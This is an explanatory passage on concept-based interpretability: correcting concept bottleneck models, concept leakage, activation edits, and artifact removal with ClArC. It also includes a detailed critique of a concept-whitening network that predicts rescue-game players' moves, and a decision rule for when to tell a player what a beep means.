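If checks like these confirm that a network relied on a ruler, someone may want to correct the diagnosis for that photograph or change the network so that it no longer uses rulers. Correcting a single prediction is easiest in a network designed to let people do this.

### Changing one concept value

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list, then predicts the answer from those values alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels for its concept. In the earlier notation, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g(x) is now the list of named concept values and h predicts the answer from them.

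Suppose such a model judges whether a knee X-ray shows severe arthritis. Each concept value lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model computes

logit = 2·narrowing + 3·spur + 0.2·calcification − 3.6.

For one patient, the model predicts 0.9 for a narrowed joint space, 0.8 for a bone spur and 0.5 for calcification. The logit is 0.7, which gives a 67% probability of severe arthritis. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an artifact of the image and changes the spur's value from 0.8 to 0. The logit falls to −1.7 and the probability to 15%, so the prediction changes to "not severe".

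The flip shows that the output depends on the model's value for bone spurs. The patient's knee has not changed. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting the model's value for swelling could likewise improve the prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

### Gains from error-free corrections

Koh and colleagues tested their models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes. Without corrections, their best model had a typical error of 0.418 on a knee scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

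They then simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours.

The design of both tests favours corrections. Radiologists use the same knee concepts to assign the grade, so the correct concept values nearly define the grade. The bird test assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

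The effect of a correction also depends on how h was trained. A model whose h learned from the true concept values did better than the others after all ten knee concepts had been corrected, but slightly worse before any correction. When Koh and colleagues trained g and h together with too little weight on the concept labels, corrections slightly increased the error. Making h linear also weakened the effect of corrections, although the models were about equally accurate before any correction. They could not explain why, but the result means that a model's accuracy on concepts and answers is not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

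More recent models have reached higher accuracy with less complete concept lists. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% on a version of the bird dataset with some concepts missing, once all the available concepts are correct. Its models add a *residual*, a set of unnamed values that carries information the concepts leave out. A large residual could make the concepts redundant, but training with simulated corrections kept the model responsive to corrections even with 500 residual values.

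*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers that use a written caption of the picture as their bottleneck. The researchers took pictures from the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added one concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers. But they chose the concept that ranked highest for the correct class, so repeating this on a new picture would require already knowing its class. The result shows that the classifier responds to its caption, but it doesn't show that a user who knows only the concepts could raise accuracy as much.

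### When the person correcting the model can be wrong

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares corrections of different quality in an artificial task with robots. These are the accuracies of a standard concept bottleneck model, which was right 83.9% of the time without corrections:

| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
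| Expert | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

With perfect values, one correction per robot provided most of the gain. The expert's first correction helped about half as much, and allowing the expert up to three corrections slightly reduced accuracy.

Some other designs did not benefit even from perfect values. ECBM fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after up to one perfect correction per robot. ProbCBM predicted the same class for every robot, and corrections rarely changed the prediction. It replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", but training had made the two vectors nearly identical. A person could therefore change a concept's displayed value with almost no effect on the input to h.

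Studies with real users are less encouraging than the simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people made two or three corrections on average. The concept values often became more accurate, but the final predictions mostly did not. The exception was an inaccurate model that the researchers tested deliberately, which was at least as accurate after lay people's corrections as before. The researchers conclude that the models' concepts mostly did not match the concepts participants were trying to adjust.

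People also have to notice the errors. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant would change a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly as when it had detected them correctly. Participants evidently recognised some errors, but the fitted odds of 0.14 mean that a typical participant changed a concept in only about 12% of the trials with errors. Leaving out people who never changed anything raises this to about 35%, so many errors would still go uncorrected.

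### Choosing which concept to ask about

An expert rarely has time to check 112 attributes, so a system needs a rule for choosing which one to ask about next. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) compares several such rules. The simplest is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In the knee example, that concept is calcification, but its weight is so small that either answer would change the probability of severe arthritis by only about 2 percentage points.

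Another rule considers how much each answer would change the prediction and how likely that answer is. If the radiologist confirmed the spur, the probability of severe arthritis would rise from 67% to 79%, and if not, it would fall to 15%. The model gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, so the average change is

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 51 ≈ 20 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 8 points for joint narrowing and 2 for calcification, so this rule selects the spur as the concept to ask about. The question can still be wasted, because a large change may lead away from the correct answer. The rule also uses the model's own concept probabilities, so it can fail to select a concept that the model predicts confidently but wrongly.

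Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these rules with an ideal one, *Skyline*, which always picks the concept whose true value would make the correct class most probable. Nobody can use Skyline on a new case because it requires the correct answer, but a model can learn to imitate it during training, when the answers are known.

The choice of concepts for the bottleneck also matters. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this choice for programs that learn to act by earning rewards. Its method selects concepts that help distinguish situations calling for different actions. When the researchers corrected a random subset of the concepts, the reward was higher than with the alternative selections by 40% in a pole-balancing task, 87% in a grid world, and only 0.5% in the video game Boxing.

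### Training that anticipates corrections

A concept bottleneck model normally encounters its first correction after training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore simulate corrections during training. They work with *concept embedding models*, in which each concept has two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". If the predicted probability is p, the model passes on

p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

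A correction sets p to 1 or 0. The two vectors are computed from the input, so they can carry details that a single number for the concept could not.

At each training step, their method corrects some concepts at random and then corrects T more, chosen by a rule that it learns along with the rest of the model. It trains the rule to imitate Skyline and penalises wrong answers both before and after the T corrections:

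loss = (L_before + γᵀ L_after) / (1 + γᵀ).

They set γ to 1.1, so an error after five corrections counts about 1.6 times as much as an error before any corrections. The full training objective also penalizes wrong concept values and departures from Skyline's choices.

Without corrections, the resulting model, *IntCEM*, was about as accurate as an ordinary concept embedding model. On birds, IntCEM scored 77.8% and the ordinary model 79.0%. Correcting a random quarter of the concepts improved IntCEM's accuracy by about 10% on birds and celebrity faces. After many random corrections, IntCEM outperformed the ordinary model even when Skyline chose the concepts for the ordinary model. Training the model to use corrections therefore mattered more here than choosing the best concepts to correct.

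Greater responsiveness has a cost, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge. IntCEM also responds more strongly to wrong corrections, including malicious ones.

### Leakage

A model's concept values can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Lee and colleagues call this *concept leakage* and note that it can raise accuracy. Suppose a bird model gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both values mean "yes", but h can use the difference to tell the species apart. If an expert confirms that the wings are black and sets the value to 1, that difference is lost, and the prediction could get worse even though the new value is correct.

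A linear h can even recover an accurate answer from meaningless concept values. Suppose an ordinary network has two activations, a and b, and its logit is just a. Someone inserts a bottleneck that calculates a + b and a − b, and labels these values "striped" and "mane". Half their sum is a, so the model is exactly as accurate as before, even though the labels are arbitrary. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that with enough concepts, this can work even for a randomly chosen bottleneck.

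Their own model has no separately fitted weights for each class. It converts both the picture and the name of a class into values for the same concepts, multiplies the two values for each concept and adds up the largest products. When limited to five concepts per prediction, its accuracy averaged 71.1% across four datasets, 2.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier bottleneck model. Removing the class weights eliminates one way for the model to bypass the concepts, but leakage remains possible because training still adjusts the concept values to improve the final answer.

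Researchers disagree about whether corrections can reveal leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a training penalty that limits how much information the concept values carry. Accuracy rose with every additional group of corrected concepts, which the researchers take as a sign of minimal leakage. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEM than in ordinary concept bottleneck or embedding models, although IntCEM gained the most from corrections. Correcting a concept in IntCEM switches between two vectors, and the selected vector can still contain leaked information. Steady gains from corrections are therefore weak evidence against leakage, at least in models that use such vectors.

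Another test is to enter deliberately wrong corrections, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if h bypasses the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that its model lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model when all the corrections were wrong, which suggests that the paper's model depended more on the named values. The researchers call this responsiveness and caution that it does not directly measure leakage.

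### Making an ordinary network correctable

Most existing networks have no concept bottleneck. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make concept corrections possible in such networks by translating them into activation edits. The method needs a small set of examples with concept labels and has three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at some layer.
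2. Enter the expert's values c′ and search for activations z′ that are close to z but for which the probe's predictions match c′.
3. Run the network's later layers on z′ to get the new prediction.

The second step minimises

λ·L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L measures the disagreement between the probe and the expert, and d is the distance between the original and edited activations. A larger λ puts more weight on matching the expert's values. Unlike the counterfactual search for mistakes described earlier, this method does not need the correct answer, only correct concept values.

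The smallest edit that satisfies the probe may not be the right one. In the example of four photographs, the bright striped photograph was at (3, 2), and the classifier detected stripes by subtracting the second activation from the first. If an expert says there are no stripes, the smallest edit moves the activations to (2.5, 2.5), the closest point where the difference is zero. But the bright plain photograph was at (2, 2), so the edit removes the stripes and also raises the brightness from 2 to 2.5, which might change the prediction for the wrong reason.

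Laguna and colleagues measure how correctable a network is by its *intervenability*, the average prediction loss before a correction minus the average loss after it. If the loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the intervenability is 0.2. They then fine-tune the network to minimise

(1 − β)·L_before + β·L_after,

where β sets the importance of accuracy after corrections. In their main experiments β is 1 and only the layers after the edit change, so the same activations and probe remain valid.

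Laguna and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The network predicted whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from radiologists' reports, such as fracture and edema. Editing the original network's activations did not improve its predictions, even though knowing that an X-ray shows a fracture should nearly settle whether there is a finding. They suggest that the network did not rely strongly on these concepts. Another possible explanation is that the edits did not change the activations as a real fracture would.

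After fine-tuning, corrections helped the network more than they did a concept bottleneck model. The network also improved without corrections. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it ranked them correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% before fine-tuning and 76.5% for the bottleneck model. Its Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, fell from 0.444 to 0.314.

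On simulated data, the method still worked when the labelled set was only 0.5% of its original size. When the concept list left out information relevant to the answer, the ordinary network outperformed the bottleneck model. Using a nonlinear probe and starting with the most uncertain concepts each made corrections more effective on a dataset of animal photographs.

As with concept whitening, a successful correction after fine-tuning is evidence only about the retrained network.

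### Removing an artifact from every prediction

If a network uses artifacts such as rulers or band-aids to diagnose skin lesions, correcting its predictions one patient at a time would be tedious. *Class artifact compensation*, or ClArC, is a family of methods that instead correct the model by suppressing the artifact's direction in the latent space. One version retrains the network with a penalty of (∇h(z)·v)², the squared directional derivative along the artifact's direction v, so the network learns to respond less to small changes along v.

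Pahde and colleagues applied the penalty to a network that had learned to use timestamps on melanoma photographs. With a pattern-based direction, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on test pictures with added timestamps but fell from 84% to 76% on clean pictures. With an ordinary classifier's direction, it rose to 59% on the timestamped pictures and fell to 82% on the clean ones. The pattern-based direction, which is the more accurate of the two, thus removed more of the shortcut but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures more.

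For real band-aids, accuracy on affected pictures stayed at 79% with every direction tested. Before correction, the network was only 5 percentage points more accurate on clean pictures, so there was little accuracy to recover.

#### Projection without retraining

A cheaper version leaves the network's weights alone and edits the activations each time it makes a prediction:

z′ = z − (v·(z − m))v.

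Here m is the average activation over examples without the artifact, so this is the earlier removal edit, except that it sets the concept activation to its average for those examples instead of zero. For several artifacts, the method removes the whole subspace spanned by their directions.

This works perfectly only if clean pictures do not vary along v. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes. Removing the hurdle direction therefore also lowers the activation along the stripe direction, as with stripes and zigzags earlier, and the later layers could then classify a zebra without a hurdle as a horse.

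Bareeva and colleagues found this overlap in a network that classifies skin lesions. Photographs of pale skin or white patches scored high along the direction for "reflection", a bright spot of light in the picture, even when they had no reflection. Pale or white skin may help with the diagnosis, so removing the direction can also remove relevant information.

#### Repairing only the predictions that need it

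Their remedy is to run the network once without edits, then rerun the later layers on edited activations if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the artifact, that a separate classifier detected the artifact, or both. An expert could also decide case by case.

They tested three networks on clean skin photographs and on copies of the test pictures with a reflection added to every one. The selective repair in this table depends on the predicted class:

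| Pictures and repair | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no repair | 83.3% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Clean, every prediction | 61.0% | 63.8% | 51.5% |
| Clean, selected predictions | 83.3% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Reflection, no repair | 50.1% | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| Reflection, every prediction | 45.1% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| Reflection, selected predictions | 59.5% | 47.7% | 65.7% |

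Editing every prediction severely reduced accuracy on clean pictures in all three networks. It also reduced accuracy on affected pictures in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. The selective repair avoided most of this loss of accuracy and improved all three networks on affected pictures, although editing every prediction improved VGG16 more on those pictures.

The best condition for applying an edit depends on the network and the artifact. In ResNet18, editing only when the artifact was detected gave an accuracy of 46.2% on pictures with reflections, which is worse than no repair. In a test with artificial birds, adding a green box to a picture made a ResNet18 predict the wrong class. Editing every prediction, or only predictions of that class, raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 100% but reduced it on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. Editing only when a detector found the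 artifact gave 97.0% on pictures with the box and 97.6% on clean ones.

Even a selective repair can make the predictions it edits less accurate. On photographs that naturally contained one of the artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% with the class condition. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the shortcut itself, since the artifacts were correlated with the diagnoses in these data, and some from useful features that share the artifact's direction. The accuracy figures don't show how much each contributed. Suppressing one direction may also leave some of the model's reliance on the artifact in place. In ResNet18, the artifact region's share of the heatmap's relevance on pictures with added reflections fell only from 23.9% to 19.1%.

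## A worked case: predicting a rescuer's next move and the meaning of a beep

ClArC changes a network so that it stops using an artifact. Oguntola and colleagues instead wanted to use concepts to decide what to tell the person whose behaviour a network predicts. Their network predicts where a player in a rescue game will go next.

### The game and its players

The game takes place in a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. A player has ten minutes to find and treat 34 victims. Ten are critical and die after five minutes. Treating a critical victim takes 15 seconds and earns 30 points, while treating each of the other 24 takes 7.5 seconds and earns 10. A critical victim is therefore worth 2 points per second of treatment and a non-critical one about 1.3, so a player who knows these figures has a reason to look for critical victims first.

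*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* (Huang et al., 2023) describes the experiment behind the recordings. The experiment was the first in a programme by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to develop software that infers what people know and helps them. Every player had a device that detected victims from the door of a room. The word "beep" appeared on the screen once if the room held only non-critical victims, and twice if it held at least one critical victim.

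The device worked for all 57 players, whom the experimenters assigned at random to three equal groups. One group learned the meaning of the beeps and the *trade-off*, the points and treatment time for each type of victim. The second group learned only the trade-off, and the third learned neither. Each player completed three missions, and Oguntola and colleagues used 75 recordings of missions.

### From a player's map to a destination

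Their system has three modules, which follow the everyday idea that people act on what they believe and want.

The *belief module* keeps a grid of the building as the player might picture it. For each square, it stores the probability of every type of block. When the player sees a block, the module treats it as certain, then gradually moves the probabilities back towards equal values to imitate forgetting.

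The *desire module* is a neural network that uses this grid to estimate the probability that the player is heading to each square. The *action module* uses A\* search, a standard method for finding short paths, to work out the player's next action, such as turning left or opening a door. The first and third modules follow fixed rules, so only the desire module learns from the recordings.

It has to learn about destinations from recordings that show only actions. Suppose a player could be heading for a victim two steps to the right, a door four steps to the left or another door eight steps to the left. The method first weights each place by one divided by its distance, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the player turns left, the method rules out the victim because the path there starts with a right turn. It then scales the two doors' weights to add up to 1, which gives probabilities of 2/3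 and 1/3.

Oguntola and colleagues trained a second network to make such inferences. For its training data, they sampled destinations and used A\* search to compute the actions for reaching them. They then applied the network to the players' real actions, and trained the desire module to match the resulting probabilities and the place that the player actually reached next.

The desire module compresses the grid into a list of activations and then expands the list into a grid of probabilities. A concept whitening layer, which aligns chosen axes with chosen concepts, comes directly after the compression. Other connections bypass this layer and carry details from the early layers to the late ones, so the prediction can depend on information that none of the concept axes capture.

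### Accuracy with and without the concepts

Three of the ten concepts were about what the player could see (a non-critical victim, a critical victim, or a door or other opening), four were periods of the mission, and three were the groups in the experiment. The labels for the first seven came directly from the recordings. The experimenters supplied the group labels, each of which applied to a whole recording.

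The network made a prediction about every half second. Oguntola and colleagues took the most frequent prediction between two stops and compared it with the next room that the player visited or the next victim that the player treated. They trained some whitened networks from scratch and started others from the weights of the network without whitening:

| Concepts in the whitening layer | From scratch | From trained weights |
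|---|---|---|
| No whitening layer | 73.0% | – |
| View only | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| View and time | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| View, time and group | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Whitening with all ten concepts raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Oguntola and colleagues attribute this gain to the structure the concepts give the latent space. Adding the three group concepts raised accuracy by 14.8 points when training started from scratch, but by only 6.2 when it started from trained weights.

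These figures compare networks trained with different labels, so they do not measure how much any one network relies on a player's knowledge, either overall or for a single prediction. Whitening with a full rotation keeps all the information in the activations, so the networks could in principle have made the same predictions whatever their concepts. The gap between 41.2% and 84.0% must therefore come from how training went. Whitening changed the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' image classifiers far less. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the gap was due to chance, but the tables contain only one figure for each network.

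The test set was also small, with 15 of the 75 recordings. Successive predictions for one player are not independent, so a few unusual players could change the result. Each player completed three missions, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets unless the split kept each player's recordings together.

### The proposal and its measure of importance

Oguntola and colleagues imagine that a player hears a beep and the network predicts that the player will pass the door. An analyst then compares the importance of concepts such as "critical victim in field of view" and "no knowledge of the beep signal's meaning". If the lack of knowledge is the most important, they suggest that telling the player what the beep means could be appropriate.

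As the measure of importance for concept j, they use

aⱼ = qⱼᵀ ẑ,

where qⱼ is the concept's column in the rotation matrix Q. But they have already defined ẑ as the whitened activations after multiplication by Qᵀ, so the formula as printed rotates them twice. Suppose q₁ is (0.6, 0.8), q₂ is (−0.8, 0.6) and the whitened activations are (1.2, 1.6), which lie exactly along q₁. One rotation gives (2, 0), so the first concept has an activation of 2 and the second has none. A second rotation would give 1.2 and −1.6. The sensible reading is that qⱼ multiplies the whitened activations before the rotation, which gives the jth number in the layer's output, as in the original whitening method. The formula for training the rotation has the same slip.

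Even on this reading, aⱼ is only a concept activation, so a high value does not show that the concept influenced the prediction. Oguntola and colleagues did not run the shuffling test that Chen and colleagues used to measure importance. The network may recognise a player who knows only the trade-off, so that the axis for such players has the highest activation, and still predict the same move for everyone at that door.

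They did test how closely the activations are related to the predictions. A decision tree given only the concept activations recovered the type of destination the network had predicted (non-critical victim, critical victim or opening) with 93.0% accuracy, and a support vector machine, another simple classifier, did so with 92.0%. However, three of the ten concepts record whether these same things are in view, and players often head for what they can see, so a classifier could score well from those three alone. The test would be relevant to the beep only if removing the group concepts lowered the accuracy, and even then it would show only that those concepts correlate with the predictions, not that they influence them.

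The average activations look plausible. When the network predicted that a player would go to an opening, "opening in view" was the most active concept. When it predicted a critical victim, the concepts for the time after five minutes were inactive, which makes sense because those victims are dead by then. But the network's input contains no clock. A critical victim waiting for treatment is a sign that less than five minutes have passed, so the time axes may partly respond to victims.

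### What the network can know about the beep

The input contains no beeps either. The beeps appeared as text on the screen, and each square of the grid holds only the probabilities of block types. So if two players have seen the same blocks, the network gets the same grid for both, even if one has just ignored two beeps and the other is passing a silent room.

The player's earlier moves might reveal whether the player understands the signal, but the grid keeps little trace of them. At each time step of about half a second, the belief module changes every probability b to

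(b + 0.01) / (1 + 0.01K),

where K is the number of block types. With five types, a probability of 1 falls to 0.96 after one step. Its distance from 0.2, the value for complete ignorance, halves about every seven seconds, and after a minute almost nothing remains. More block types make forgetting faster. It is therefore unclear how the network could tell from the grid which group a player belonged to, and the higher accuracy with group concepts does not show that it could.

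The design also oddly treats knowledge of the signal as changing what players want rather than what they believe. A player who knows what two beeps mean should become confident that there is a critical victim behind the door, which is a change in belief. But the belief module ignores beeps and applies the same rules to every player, so any effect of knowing the signal has to come through the desire module.

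The ten concepts also don't include "no knowledge of the beep signal's meaning". Two of the three groups lacked this knowledge, and each has its own axis, which also encodes whether the player knew the trade-off. An analyst would have to combine the two axes, but Oguntola and colleagues give no rule for doing so.

The labels may also go out of date during the experiment, because they record only what the experimenters taught. A player who notices two beeps before several rooms with critical victims can work out the pattern. Huang and colleagues also mention a player who had learned both the signal and the trade-off but treated whichever victim came first during the first mission, and began to use the beeps and favour critical victims only in the second.

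A player who passes a door after a single beep may be making a good choice. One beep means the room has no critical victims, so a player who knows both the signal and the trade-off has good reason to move on during the first five minutes. An uninformed player might enter the same room. Passing a door after two beeps is better evidence of ignorance, although the player may already have searched the room or be short of time.

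### What players gained from knowing the signal

Huang and colleagues did measure how players with different knowledge performed. These are the scores per mission, averaged over the three missions:

| What the players learned | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and trade-off | 398.42 | 34.41 |
| Trade-off only | 366.49 | 45.06 |
| Neither | 342.37 | 67.47 |

Players who learned both scored significantly higher than those who learned neither. The effect of the signal is the difference between the first two groups, about 32 points, or roughly one extra critical victim per mission. With 19 players in each group, their means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about 5 to 58 points. Estimating the spread from all three groups instead gives about −1 to 65. So knowing the signal probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

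Random assignment makes this the best available evidence that telling players about the beep would help. But the players learned the meaning before their first mission, whereas the proposal would interrupt a mission to explain it. All the players who learned the signal also knew the trade-off, so the experiment didn't test explaining the beep to someone who knew neither. Two beeps are less useful to a player who doesn't know that critical victims earn more points.

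### Recognising a player who does not know

The benefit also depends on finding the players who need the information. In the same experiment, Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021, *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks*) tried to infer from a player's whole route whether the player knew what the beeps meant. They compared the player's room choices with those of two simulated players, one who understood the beeps and one who did not. Each simulated player estimates how many points per unit of time each room will probably yield, and chooses a room with probability proportional to e^(5U), where U is that estimate.

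Suppose the beeps make one room worth 0.5 and another 0.3 to a player who understands them, while both look worth 0.4 to a player who does not. The first player chooses the better room with probability 0.73, and the second with probability 0.5. Since a third of the players knew the signal, the chance that a player knows it rises from 33% to 42% when that player chooses the better room. The method repeats this calculation each time the player leaves a room.

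It correctly classified 13 of the 18 players who knew the signal and 22 of the 36 who did not. This is better than chance (p = 0.04), but assuming that nobody knew the signal would have given 36 correct answers, one more than the method's 35. Five of the 27 players it judged uninformed knew what the beeps meant. A player's route evidently gives some indication of whether they knew the signal, but a weak one, even when the method uses the whole mission and takes the beeps into account.

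People found these judgments no easier. In *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, Li, Zheng and colleagues showed 50 observers clips of eight people playing a similar game. The observers correctly judged whether a player knew what the beep meant only 46.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They did much better at judging whether a player knew about the victims (74.0%). They correctly predicted whether a player would enter a room only 31.2% of the time.

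Huang and colleagues had three observers watch recordings of missions and infer which of the three groups each player was in. They were right 61.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Three software agents, which also had survey answers and detailed logs, were right between 64% and 80% of the time. One of them, from Sycara's team, used a modular neural network and reached 74.7%. These figures suggest software can recognise the groups reasonably well when it has enough data. They do not measure how well it recognises ignorance of the signal in particular, because the groups also differ in knowledge of the trade-off, which seems easier to see.

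### A later concept layer

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) use a concept layer without whitening. They object that whitening assumes concepts do not overlap. Concepts always overlapped in the rescue game, since a player could be in the fourth minute, know only the trade-off and have a door in view at the same time.

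The new layer is a kind of concept bottleneck for programs that learn to act by earning rewards. It predicts named beliefs, such as whether a door is locked, and training compares them with the true state of the simulated world. The layer also has a residual, and the program uses both the beliefs and the residual to choose its action. To keep the residual from duplicating the beliefs, training reduces the *mutual information* between them, which is zero only when they are statistically independent.

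This addresses a weakness of the rescue network, which let information about a concept bypass the whitening layer. But a program can still act on the residual without using the beliefs.

The researchers tested the layer in a simple simulated game with two landmarks, one of which was the target. A team of agents tried to stay close to the target without revealing it to an opponent. The team's average reward was 1.89 when neither side had a concept layer and 2.21 when both did. It rose to 2.76 when the team's agents also earned a reward for predicting the other agents' beliefs. The researchers call these results preliminary. The rewards measure how well the agents played, not whether their beliefs explain their actions.

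Predicting another agent's beliefs is closer to the beep problem than predicting a destination is. But in this game, training could compare each prediction with the belief values inside the other agent. A human player has no such values to read out, so a rescue model would need another source of labels, such as asking players during the game what they think two beeps mean.

### Turning the proposal into a test

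No one in the 2021 study used an explanation to decide what to tell a player. As future work, Oguntola and colleagues propose changing a concept activation, seeing how the predicted destination changes, and then searching for the closest belief grid that would produce the same change. Changing the activation would test whether the prediction relies on that concept. The search could return a grid with a victim behind the door, but not one in which the player understands the beep, because the grid describes only the blocks in the building.

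A fair test would need a model whose input includes the beeps and the time, and a separate concept for knowing the signal. A fourth group of players who learn only the signal would help separate that concept from the trade-off. The researchers could then train the model several times and test it on players left out of training. If the concept axis could not distinguish informed from uninformed players among them, there would be no reason to continue.

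The next check is to edit the model's activation at a particular door. Suppose the device has beeped twice and the model predicts a 30% chance that the player will enter. The researchers would move the activation along the signal-knowledge axis to a value typical of informed players and rerun the later layers. If the chance rises to 60%, and edits of the same size along random axes have little effect, the prediction relied on that axis. If nothing changes, the connections that bypass the layer could still carry information about the player's knowledge, so the researchers would have to edit those as well.

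The existing recordings could show whether real players behave as the edited model predicts. Because the experimenters assigned the lessons at random, we can take the players who knew the trade-off and compare how often those who had and hadn't been taught the signal entered rooms after two beeps. If the players taught the signal entered only 5 percentage points more often, a predicted increase of 30 points would greatly overstate the lesson's effect. The comparison is most reliable at the first double beep of the first mission, because the two groups have explored different rooms by the time they reach later doors.

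The last check requires new players. Whenever the explanation attributed a predicted move mainly to the player's ignorance of the signal, a computer would decide at random whether to tell the player what the beep meant or send a message of similar length with no useful content. The researchers would compare the players' next moves and final scores. They would also tell players what the beep meant at some moments when the explanation attributed the move mainly to a different concept. If this helped just as much, the information would be useful, but the explanation would not have helped choose when to give it.

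Such a trial would be feasible. With the spread of scores that Huang and colleagues found, about 25 players in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 32 points. If a mid-mission message had only half that effect, each group would need about 100 players.

Later rescue experiments provide other settings for testing the proposal. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023), three players leave numbered markers for one another, and one of them has a different list of what the numbers mean. The experimenters know who has which list, so they could check whether a model finds the misunderstanding. In *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe data from an experiment on agents that advise teams of three or withhold advice. To test the proposal, such agents would have to use concept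 scores to decide when to give advice.

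## When an explanation justifies telling or advising a person

Suppose the tests proposed for the rescue network succeed. A researcher establishes that the network predicted a player would pass a door because its activations represented the player as not knowing what the beep means. Telling the player could still be pointless, because the tests examined the network and the message is for the player. The explanation justifies the message only if four things are true:

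1. The prediction depends on the concept.
2. The concept is true of this player, who really does not know what the beep means.
3. Not knowing is what makes the player pass the door.
4. A message would give the player this knowledge at an acceptable cost.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose the network does not use the player's ignorance. It bases its prediction that the player will pass this door on the presence of a victim further down the corridor, and the ignorance concept scores high only because its direction is inaccurate. If the player is in fact ignorant of the signal and is passing the door for that reason, the message will still help. Telling the player is then a good decision only by luck, and the next high score may lead to a bad decision.

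The network's prediction may also rely on the player not understanding the signal, and the network may be wrong about this player. Someone who understands the signal may move like someone who does not, for instance because they have already searched the room. Editing the activations cannot reveal this mistake, so the researcher has to ask the player, or compare the network's scores for many players with what those players know.

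A player's ignorance of the signal may not affect their move. Someone hurrying to a critical victim at the end of the corridor may pass the door whether or not they know what two beeps mean. To find out whether ignorance matters at such doors, the researcher needs to compare players who had the lesson on the signal with players who didn't, as described earlier.

Finally, the player may be too busy to read the message, or may lose more time reading it than the information saves.

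A doctor who sees a high score for "dehydration" in a network that predicts kidney injury faces the same questions. An examination can show whether the patient is dehydrated. No edit to the network can settle the medical questions of whether dehydration threatens this patient's kidneys and whether fluids would do more good than harm.

### A rule for deciding whether to tell

A simple calculation shows where the concept score fits in. Suppose that explaining the beep gains 20 points if the player does not know what it means and nothing if the player does. In either case, the interruption costs 4 points. If p is the probability that the player does not know, the expected benefit is

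20p − 4.

This is positive when p is greater than 0.2. The concept score does not appear in the rule, so it can help only as evidence about p or the size of the gain.

The evidence is often unnecessary. In the rescue experiment, two thirds of the players had not learned the signal, so p was about 0.67 before anyone looked at a network. The expected benefit of telling a randomly chosen player is about 9 points, so the best policy is to tell everyone.

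A score becomes useful when most players already know. Suppose that only 10 players in 100 do not know the signal, and that a high score occurs for 6 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90:

| | Does not know | Knows | Share who do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Low score | 4 | 81 | 5% |

Telling all 100 players would gain 200 points and lose 400. Telling only the 15 with a high score would gain 120 and lose 60. The score is useful here because high scores are much more common among players who do not know the signal, which a researcher can establish only by comparing scores with what players actually know.

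The method of Yang and colleagues, which inferred knowledge from a player's route, would fall slightly short of the threshold. It classified as uninformed 61% of the players who did not know the signal, but also 28% of those who did. Applied to the same 100 players, it would pick out about 31, of whom about 6, or just under 20%, would not know the signal.

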